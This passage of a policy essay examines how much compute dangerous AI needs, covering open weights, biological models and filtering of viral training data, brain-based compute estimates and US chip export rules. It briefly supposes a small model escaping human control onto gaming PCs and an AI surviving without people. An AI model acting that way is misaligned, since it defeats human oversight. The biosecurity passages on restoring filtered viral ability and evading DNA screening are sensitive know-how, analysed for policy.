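Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of distilling its models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking customers who collect outputs for training. The effect could be considerable if the makers of open-weight models rely heavily on distilling closed ones, but it would be smaller if distillation is only one factor among several.

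It would also help less once strong open-weight models exist, because people can train new models on their outputs too, and nobody can monitor how these models are used. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, in the last phase of training its own model.

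### After the weights are public

Once a developer has released a dangerous model, the compute it took to train no longer limits who can use it. A rule that limits large training runs can prevent a release but not undo one. People who want to use the model need only enough hardware to run it, or to fine-tune it if it lacks something they want. One gaming card is enough to run or fine-tune a model of 30 billion parameters.

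The lag gives governments and companies time to prepare, but it doesn't keep a specific ability from the public for long. A reader commenting on *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* argues that an open model can be good enough for some purposes however far ahead closed models are. The commenter was thinking of useful work such as programming, but the same is true of harmful work, such as helping a novice follow a known recipe for a weapon.

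Compute still limits how much somebody can do with a model. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B takes about 29 minutes per task on its index, even on datacentre hardware. At that speed, one copy could complete about 50 tasks a day. That is plenty for someone working on a single project, but an attack on thousands of organisations at once would need many copies. A small model that escaped human control would have more places to run than a large one, since it could use gaming PCs as well as datacentres.

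Public weights also help defenders. A small company or volunteer software project can search its own code for flaws without sending it to anyone or waiting for a large developer to grant access to a restricted model. Researchers can examine the parameters directly and run safeguard tests that a closed model's maker might not allow. If only a few companies had capable models, everyone else would depend on them for protection. Large American developers also have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that they are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their advantage. Their warnings may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to check them carefully.

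The case for releasing models openly is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. But defenders have to repair every serious flaw and get users to install the updates, and many hospitals and factories run old software that nobody maintains. In biology, a model may help design a vaccine as well as a pathogen, but the vaccine still has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution.

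## Biological models: dangerous ability from narrower training

Biology is the most likely exception to a single compute floor for every danger. A general language model learns biology among many other subjects from trillions of words of text, while a biological model learns only from data such as DNA or protein sequences. The biological model can predict what a mutation does or propose a new protein, usually after much less training than a language model needs, but it can't explain a laboratory procedure.

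### Evo 2 and other biological models

Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with Nvidia and several universities. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe how it learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms:

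6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Training Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, took about two-thirds of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Researchers can use Evo 2 to estimate whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to cause disease, or to generate new DNA sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome. The Arc Institute released the parameters, the code and the training data.

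FMAI Hub's *Evo 2* reports that training the model took 2,048 H100s, as many chips as DeepSeek used. At 35% utilisation, the training would take about five weeks, and renting the chips would cost about $7 million at the November 2026 median price. The table compares Evo 2 with other biological models and two language models. The figures for the two smaller versions of Evo 2 come from the same formula, and the others are estimates by Brixi and colleagues.

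| Model | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Arithmetic on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | 3.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,400 years |
| Evo 2 40B | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 970 years |
| ESM3 (largest version) | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 460 years |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 260 years |
| Evo 2 7B | DNA | 9 × 10^22 | 40 years |
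| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5 years |
| Evo 2 1B | DNA | 7 × 10^21 | 3 years |

Most biological models are far smaller than these. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Known training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. An RTX 5090 could do 10^17 FLOP in under half an hour. About a fifth of the models are fine-tuned versions of an earlier one.

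Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on data than on compute, and that this may be even more true of abilities relevant to misuse. Billions of protein sequences are public, but biologists have worked out in detail what only a small fraction of those proteins do, and more chips cannot supply the missing measurements. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that tools built for one task still outperform large biological models on that task. These specialised tools also tend to be cheaper to train. By Epoch AI's count, the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

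### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Arc excluded from Evo 2's training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. It wanted to publish the model without helping anyone design a human virus. The released model's predictions of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results, and when the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the output was close to random. But Brixi and colleagues warn that further training might get around the exclusion. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, also removed many viral proteins from the training data of its open version.

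In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how long this kind of protection lasts. They trained a protein model in five sizes, with and without viral data. Leaving the data out made the models worse at handling viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models' skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered models' did.

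But a small amount of further training restored almost all of the lost performance, and even for the largest model the computing cost was far below the price of a gaming card. Larger models took more compute to restore, so the protection might work better for a model like Evo 2, which has 13 times as many parameters as the largest one in the study. The tests measured skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody knows how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm.

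The models regained the missing skill only from sequences of the kinds of virus that the team had left out. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to sensitive data, or to the models themselves. It is late to restrict existing protein data, most of which is already public, but data controls could still work for new laboratory measurements.

### Toxic molecules from an old Mac

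A 2022 chemistry experiment needed even less hardware. Urbina and co-workers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, took the AI software they normally used to look for new drugs and used it to look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, it generated 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

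Even if the Mac performed a trillion operations per second, which is a generous estimate, six hours of work would come to only 2 × 10^16 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of the compute used to train Evo 2. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out any compute the company had used to develop its software. But adding any plausible amount for that would still leave the total far below the compute used to train a leading language model.

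The number 40,000 is less alarming than it sounds, because the experiment took place entirely on a computer. It did not establish how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make. It did show that proposing candidates takes practically no compute. That result doesn't extend to producing a weapon, because most of that work happens away from the computer.

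### The 10^23 threshold

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their safety tests and security measures to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. For a model trained "primarily" on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace both provisional thresholds with a proper definition.

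The threshold was lower for biological models because they can be risky without being large. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that such tools might help someone design a new pathogen or toxin, or alter a genetic sequence so that safety screening misses it. The general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have caught these models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found only one biological model above even the lower threshold, the Chinese xTrimoPGLM-100B. It was trained for over five months on 768 A100s, the datacentre chip that preceded the H100, but this was still only about 1/170 of the general threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the lower threshold.

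The order gave no calculation to show that biological models become dangerous at 10^23 FLOP. The threshold seems instead to have been chosen to cover the largest models of the day without burdening hundreds of small academic projects. It would have covered the full-sized Evo 2, which took 22 times that much compute to train, but not the 7-billion-parameter version, which took slightly less than the threshold.

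Epoch AI also pointed out that the word "primarily" left a gap. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be trained on every known protein sequence and still learn mostly from text. Neither threshold would then have required its developer to report it, even if it was better at biology than a smaller model that had to be reported.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 10^26 figure has since reappeared in state law, but the 10^23 threshold ended with the order. Some of the order's other biological measures survived. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a later order, 14292, renewed a rule that institutions receiving federal research money must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen purchases. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for enforcing that rule instead of relying on institutions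 to declare that they comply.

### Which tools are most open to misuse

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the most systematic assessment of biological tools. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), they found 1,131 tools and scored 57 of the most advanced on what a malicious user could do with each and how mature and available it was.

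The team put 13 of the 57 tools in the highest category, "Red", and another 15 in a middle category that calls for a case-by-case check. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source. Several of them can, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Such tools are hard to ban outright because vaccine developers also want these predictions. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to risk, with the riskiest tools open only to users with a legitimate need.

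Zakaria gives no compute figures for individual tools but reports that many biological tools need only modest compute and open data, and that hardware export restrictions often do not affect them. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had already concluded that restricting compute would not work for such small models. The 57 tools come from 24 countries, and Epoch AI finds that universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models. Excluding leading language models, only 1.4% of those models have any documented safeguards.

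Lowering the threshold below 10^23 FLOP would soon make it impractical. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP would still miss many specialised tools, yet a hobbyist with an RTX 5090 could reach it in about five months. Regulators would have to inspect many harmless academic projects to find a few risky ones, and knowing how much compute each project used would do little to help them identify the risky ones.

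### From a design to a weapon

A common reply is that a design is not a weapon. Somebody still has to obtain the materials, make the substance or organism, and test whether it behaves as the model predicted. Each step can fail. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and rarely write it down.

Testing is a serious obstacle because the predictions are often wrong. NTI reports that biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses and to handle anything very different from their training data. A user who can't tell good designs from bad ones has to try many of them in a laboratory, which takes time and money and increases the risk of being caught.

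Some AI designs work. Zakaria describes an experiment in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made viruses from them that killed bacteria in the laboratory. The experiment took skilled people and a well-equipped laboratory, and such viruses don't infect humans. The result weakens the argument that AI designs are mere speculation, but it provides little evidence about what an untrained person could do.

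Untrained people would need help with the practical work, which general language models might provide. The Belfer Center, at Harvard University, considers lower barriers the most immediate risk, because language models can help users interpret procedures, solve problems and make up for missing experience. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored higher than every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. The results were less clear when the model had to carry out tasks as an agent. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

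Researchers disagree about what such scores mean for a real attack. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users through developing a biological weapon. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says language models are only on the verge of giving novices meaningful help. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found the research immature and often speculative.

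Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* takes a position in between. It finds no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because existing tests reveal so little. But it considers Anthropic's decision to add stricter safeguards largely justified, because the tests suggest the risk is plausible. That seems the fairest reading of the 2025 evidence, although models have improved a great deal since then.

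Laboratory experiments with people would be more informative than written tests, but there are few of them. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* mentions one, a randomised trial by the research organisations Active Site and METR of how much language models help novices with biological work. Even in a good trial, researchers can only give participants harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and better models are usually available by the time they publish.

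AI agents may lower another barrier, the expertise needed to use biological tools. A novice who cannot install a protein-design program or interpret its output might be able to ask an agent to do both. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by leading AI companies, warns that an agent and a biological tool together may have capabilities that tests of each alone would miss.

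The least training compute needed for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon therefore depends on who is using it. A trained biologist with a laboratory may need only a specialised tool trained with 10^22 FLOP or less. A novice would also need a general model good enough to operate the tool and teach laboratory work, and the general models that come closest were trained with hundreds or thousands of times as much compute.

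Some safeguards target laboratory work and materials instead of compute. In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that they include controlling access to sensitive tools and data, making weapon materials harder to get and watching for signs of misuse. Screening DNA orders is one such safeguard, but it needs constant updating. Microsoft researchers found that AI-altered sequences could get past the screening tools DNA suppliers used, and this finding prompted work on better detection.

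## The estimate that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI

Biological tools can take little compute to train because they are narrow. Some researchers suspect that a general AI could also need little compute, and their main evidence is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Researchers can estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to match the brain, and that much compute should be enough for human-level intelligence if somebody can find the right program.

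The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this amount is small. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090, then a top gaming card, would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Byrnes counts an AI as human-level if it is as good as the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science and technology. He also assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for three years and have spent that time making it more efficient, so the 75% is not an estimate of how likely anyone is to build one.

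### Counting the brain's signals

The brain's neurons send one another electrical pulses across junctions called synapses. The estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the number of pulses each receives per second and by the number of operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one pulse. Carlsmith (2020) used this method in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and Byrnes narrowed the ranges.

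| Step | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14–10^15 | 10^14 |
| Pulses per synapse per second | 0.1–1 | 0.1–1, probably near 0.1 |
| Pulses through synapses per second | 10^13–10^15 | 10^13–10^14 |
| FLOP per pulse | 1–100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13–10^17 | 10^13–10^14 |

Byrnes traces the higher synapse count to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that assumed every neuron has as many synapses as one densely connected type. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per pulse in case the receiving cell does something complicated. Byrnes thinks one FLOP is enough, partly because he finds plausible a theory in which the cell performs only a few simple logical operations.

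Byrnes would then divide the total by about 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is vastly faster than having the laptop simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to get a perfectly faithful imitation of it to run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC, while 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s ran good-enough imitations.

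The console example gives a saving of about 120-fold, close to the 100 that Byrnes uses and admits he doesn't justify, but nobody knows whether the brain resembles a console in this respect. His conclusion doesn't depend on the saving if the RTX 4090 runs at its advertised 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, because one card then nearly reaches 10^14 FLOP/s, which he treats as a very conservative upper limit. At the 35% utilisation that DeepSeek achieved in training, however, it would take three or four cards to reach 10^14 FLOP/s. One card is then enough only if the true requirement is lower, whether because of the saving or because neurons fire rarely.

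### Ten gigabytes of memory, or a hundred

The AI also has to fit in the card's memory. One byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would come to 100,000 GB, which would fill more than 4,000 RTX 4090s. Byrnes thinks that the brain stores far less information than that, and he uses GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, as a measuring stick:

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which would probably compress to about 100 GB.
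2. It holds perhaps 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person, so a person's share would take about 1 GB.
3. Knowledge of this kind occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB.

To accumulate 10 GB, a person would have to permanently store 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems like rather a lot to Byrnes. Yet 10 GB is only one bit per thousand synapses. He suggests that the brain can store so little per synapse because synapses calculate as well as store. A fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses, whereas a computer can keep one copy and fetch it each time.

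The RTX 4090 reads its memory at 1,000 GB/s, so it could read all 10 GB a hundred times a second. Byrnes expects this to be plenty, since people don't search everything they know each time they have a thought, which is why they sometimes need a reminder to recall something.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone would take about 3 GB even when well compressed, so Byrnes raised his upper limit for a brain from 10 GB to 100 GB. He kept both of his probabilities, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. 100 GB is about four times the memory of an RTX 4090, so most of it would have to be stored in the PC's slower ordinary memory. The new limit is still consistent with the claim that one PC could run a human-level AI, but it makes it less certain that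 the AI would run at human speed.

The other correction was that a system needs more memory to learn than to store what it has learned. Byrnes thinks the extra memory would hold a huge number of unlikely guesses about the world, in case one turns out to be right. This would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. It also means a card with enough memory to run a human-level AI might have far too little to train it. Byrnes thinks such an AI would have to keep learning while in use, but he guesses it would need the extra memory less than 1% of the time.

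Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, disagreed in the comments. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a grid representing them would be mostly zeros, and the card would spend most of its operations on those zeros. Cannell calculated that a brain-like network would take about 10^17 FLOP/s on such hardware. The network would also have to read so much data for each operation that it would need 100 RTX 4090s. Cannell thought that storing the same knowledge more compactly would not help, because using it would then take more arithmetic.

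Byrnes replied that GPT-3 is compact and yet seems to use a tenth as much arithmetic per "thought" as the brain's language areas. The comparison is shaky. Byrnes counted 3 × 10^11 FLOP for one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, but the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter gives about 10^12, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to threefold. The comparison also equates processing one token with a third of a second of human thought. Neither Byrnes nor the person he was answering has a measurement that would settle the question.

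### Estimates a billion times apart

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, after dividing by 100 | 10^11–10^12 | about 1/800 to 1/80 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10^14 | about 1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 12 |
| Carlsmith, top of the main range | 10^17 | 1,200 |
| Metaculus forecast | 3 × 10^17 | 3,600 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% likely to be too little | 10^21 | 12 million |

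Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from parts of it that computers can already imitate. An image classifier that handles ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, needs 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on what small share of the brain's work the classifier is assumed to match and how much worse than a person it is assumed to be. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". Neural networks that imitate the retina suggest higher totals, up to 10^20 FLOP/s. The physics of erasing information gives a looser limit, because an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s.

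In January 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI with human parity would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers this figure at least 3,000 times too high. He suspects that some forecasters expected no important new algorithms. Others may have pictured a huge language model passing Metaculus's test by brute force, since the test is much easier than matching von Neumann.

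Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, has made a far lower guess. He said in a discussion that he would not be surprised if people could eventually build a human-level AI that ran on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer performed roughly 10^8 operations per second, about a million times fewer than an RTX 4090. He added that a superintelligence could probably build one that ran on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim. He doubts the second because a 286 could address only 16 MB of memory and would be too slow even to process live video.

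Yudkowsky's remark about 1995 was about the limit of what people might achieve and was not a forecast. He thought getting fairly close to that limit could take a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes thinks it makes little practical difference whether a human-level AI needs a 1995 computer or an RTX 4090. About 130,000 of the cards had been sold by the time he wrote, mostly to individuals, so the hardware would be beyond anyone's control either way.

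### From running to training

All these figures are for running a finished AI. The simplest brain-based estimate of training compute multiplies the brain's speed by the length of a human life so far:

10^14 FLOP/s × 30 years (950 million seconds) ≈ 10^23 FLOP

An RTX 5090 performs about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP a year at 35% utilisation. At that rate, the card would run this AI at about three-quarters of human speed, so it would take about 40 years to give the AI 30 years of experience.

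| Assumed speed of the brain | Compute for 30 years | Time on one RTX 5090 | Rent on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 FLOP/s (after Byrnes's discount) | 10^21 FLOP | 5 months | $3,100 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^23 FLOP | 40 years | $310,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 400 years | $3.1 million |

Whether one person with one gaming card could train a human-level AI in a reasonable time therefore depends on the hundredfold discount, the least supported number in the argument. Without it, training on that card would take decades. But a group that rented a server with eight H100s would need only about 14 months, if the model fitted into its memory, so even the middle row would put training within reach of a great many people.

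Byrnes makes the same point by noting that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that training an AI takes several hundred million times the compute of running one copy for a year. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms differ.

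He doesn't think it matters much for regulation, because he expects the parameters of any trained human-level AI to leak sooner or later, and people could then adapt it cheaply. That conclusion seems hasty. If training takes a large cluster, governments can at least delay the first such AI by controlling clusters, and developers may be able to protect its parameters for a while. Governments have very little to control if training takes $310,000 of rented chips.

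The hardware needed to run an AI does matter in some other arguments that Byrnes discusses. One concerns whether an AI could survive without people. If each robot it controlled needed 10,000 high-end chips, it could not wipe out humanity without losing the industry that keeps it running, but if each needed only one gaming card, it might rebuild an economy from salvaged parts. Another argument is that inventing human-level AI early would be safer because fewer chips would be available to it. If a gaming PC is enough, there are already too many chips for that to help.

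### Cotra's much larger numbers

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimate combines six comparisons, called biological anchors. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report.

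| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 20 |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% | 200,000 |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60 million |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% | 20 billion |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 2 million |
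| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 200 trillion |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low. The three middle rows assume that the network needs as much data as machine-learning trends suggest for its size. They differ in how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. If that takes seconds, training needs relatively little computation, but if it takes years, testing each change requires years of computation.

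Even Cotra's lifetime anchor is 100,000 times the 10^23 FLOP calculated above. One reason is that she used Carlsmith's higher estimates of the brain's speed. Another, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, is that she assumed human designs were roughly 300 times worse than the brain, after comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of that blog, objected that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Epoch AI explains that Cotra then raised the lifetime figure from about 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, partly because the lower number implied a substantial chance that systems no larger than AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, would already transform the world.

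Cotra's median date for such an AI was 2050. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judged that the report's premises had held up impressively but that its conclusion was 20 years too late. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that estimating the compute needed was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

If Cotra's large anchors are too high, that supports Byrnes's side of the argument only slightly. If a world-changing AI took 10^28 FLOP to train, most of the estimates in Cotra's table would be too high, but the training would still require far more computing power than gaming cards could provide.

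### Why language models take so much more

The estimate for one lifetime is strangely low compared with companies' past training runs. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, three times the lifetime figure, and GPT-3 could not do the work of a competent adult, let alone von Neumann. So if 10^23 FLOP can be enough to train a human-level AI, developers would need different methods from the ones they use now.

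Today's models learn from far more text than any person. Somebody who listened to speech at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day for 30 years, would hear about 800 million words, or about a billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), suggests that neural networks make up for relatively weak reasoning by training on massive amounts of data. Some of the training compute also goes toward breadth that a person lacks, since a language model learns dozens of languages and something about nearly every subject.

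A larger model needs more arithmetic for each token and also needs more tokens to make good use of its size, so the cost of training grows with the square of the number of parameters. Barak starts from $5 million for GPT-3, with about 100 billion parameters, and calculates that a model with 100 trillion, one for each synapse in Byrnes's estimate of the human brain, would cost $5 trillion. Barak warns that nobody knows how many parameters correspond to a synapse, but the calculation shows how much Byrnes's argument relies on a different way of learning.

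The brain may simply be a large model trained on little data. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a network of the brain's size would ideally train for millions of years, but early humans died long before that. Cannell similarly argues that the brain can add synapses more easily than it can add time to learn. He estimates that the brain's language areas use 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP up to adulthood, at most a thirtieth of what GPT-3's training took. Byrnes thinks this explanation is partly right but doubts that it accounts for most of the difference.

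Evolution may account for much of the rest. A newborn's brain already has a layout, rules for changing its connections, and drives that direct a child's attention to faces, voices and things to play with. The lifetime sum leaves out the computation evolution took to produce these. Cotra's evolution anchor is an attempt to estimate that computation. It assumes that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time, each doing as much computation as a tiny worm, which adds up to 10^41 FLOP over the course of evolution.

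Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution's search because, unlike evolution, they don't search blindly. Byrnes thinks the useful part of the brain's design consists mostly of structure and settings that a small team could find by trial and error. The trials would still take compute, and if finding the right design took a thousand lifetimes of training, they would use 10^26 FLOP. Many trials could be much shorter than a lifetime, though some flaws might appear only late. Training with the final design could be cheap enough for a hobbyist even if only a large company could afford the search.

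### What the brain can and cannot prove

Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. By counting its bricks, a builder can learn how many are enough for a bridge, but not the fewest that would do or how to build one. Likewise, the brain shows at most that some algorithm could run on this little computing power, and only if the estimates of how much arithmetic the brain does are right. It doesn't show when anyone will find that algorithm. Byrnes himself is confident that building an AI of von Neumann's ability requires important new ideas.

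He lists several ways his estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with brute-force computation. Human-level AI would then still need a large cluster for years after it was first built. He also worries that he has misunderstood memory, in which case an AI might need 10,000 GB or more.

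Progress since 2023 has made it more believable that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI. Language models that fit on one gaming card are now six to twelve months behind the best, and a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB when compressed, close to Byrnes's first estimate for a brain. This progress doesn't support the claim about training, because developers trained these models with far more compute than a gaming card could supply.

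Byrnes argues that it matters whether a gaming PC could run a human-level AI, even if large clusters could run far more capable ones. Some people think it hardly matters, because the owners of those clusters could protect everyone else. Byrnes answers that an AI capable of starting a pandemic can do so whether or not a better AI exists. The owners of the better one may fail to coordinate, find that attack is easier than defence, or not try. He points out that governments have not managed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, despite all the clever people and powerful institutions in the world. This example fits biology well but is less convincing for cyberattacks, where stronger models can help defenders.

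Others argue that the first human-level AI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster, and that by the time efficient versions exist, people will have capable AI helpers to advise them. Byrnes replies that far more experiments take place on small clusters than on large ones. A start-up or university group that found a much better method might develop it to human level on whatever chips it had. This is possible, but the largest past advances did not happen that way. His stronger reply is that having AI helpers later does not excuse people from planning now for what happens when everyone has the same technology.

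### A world with many builders

Asya Bergal of the research group AI Impacts described the worst version of this future in the essay *AGI in a vulnerable world*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI.) In Bergal's scenario, a very large number of people become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. In a similar scenario, somebody builds a safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from the unsafe ones that soon follow.

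Bergal argued that large organisations made most of the advances in machine learning, but that small teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources. Researchers published freely, and a company that stopped publishing would find it harder to recruit. Bergal also doubted that large organisations could keep their software from a determined thief. If individuals also got access to much more compute, and safe AGI was much harder to build than unsafe AGI, the world could become vulnerable quite suddenly.

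The leading companies now publish little about their best models, which should slow imitation, and gaming cards have become much more expensive. But a method that needs as little computing power as the one Byrnes imagines would make the price of a card almost irrelevant. Secrecy would then be the main thing stopping thousands of others from copying the first builder, which is why Bergal suggests investing heavily in information security. That would not help if the first builder were a university group that had already published its method.

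## US export rules for the RTX 4090 and for rented chips

A government that wants to control computing power has to define which chips count. The United States faced this problem in October 2023, when it tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. The new limits were meant for datacentre chips but also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090. In November 2026, the United States extended the limits to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These rules target Chinese companies and the Chinese military, not hobbyists, but they are the main attempt so far to draw a legal line between gaming cards and AI chips.

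### The 4,800 line

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Gaming cards have slow links, so the rule did not cover them. Nor did it cover the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, because Nvidia had cut its link speed to 400 GB/s. A law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, describes the 2023 changes as closing loopholes. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the condition about links. It relies mainly on a number called total processing performance (TPP):

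TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Multiplying by the number of bits makes a chip's speeds with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers comparable. An H100 gets about 15,800 either way (1,979 × 8 or 989 × 16). If the results differ, the rule uses the highest one, excluding speeds that depend on skipping zeros.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The A100, Nvidia's leading datacentre chip from 2020, has 4,992, so the line is just below it. The RTX 4090 came out two years after the A100 and can perform 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

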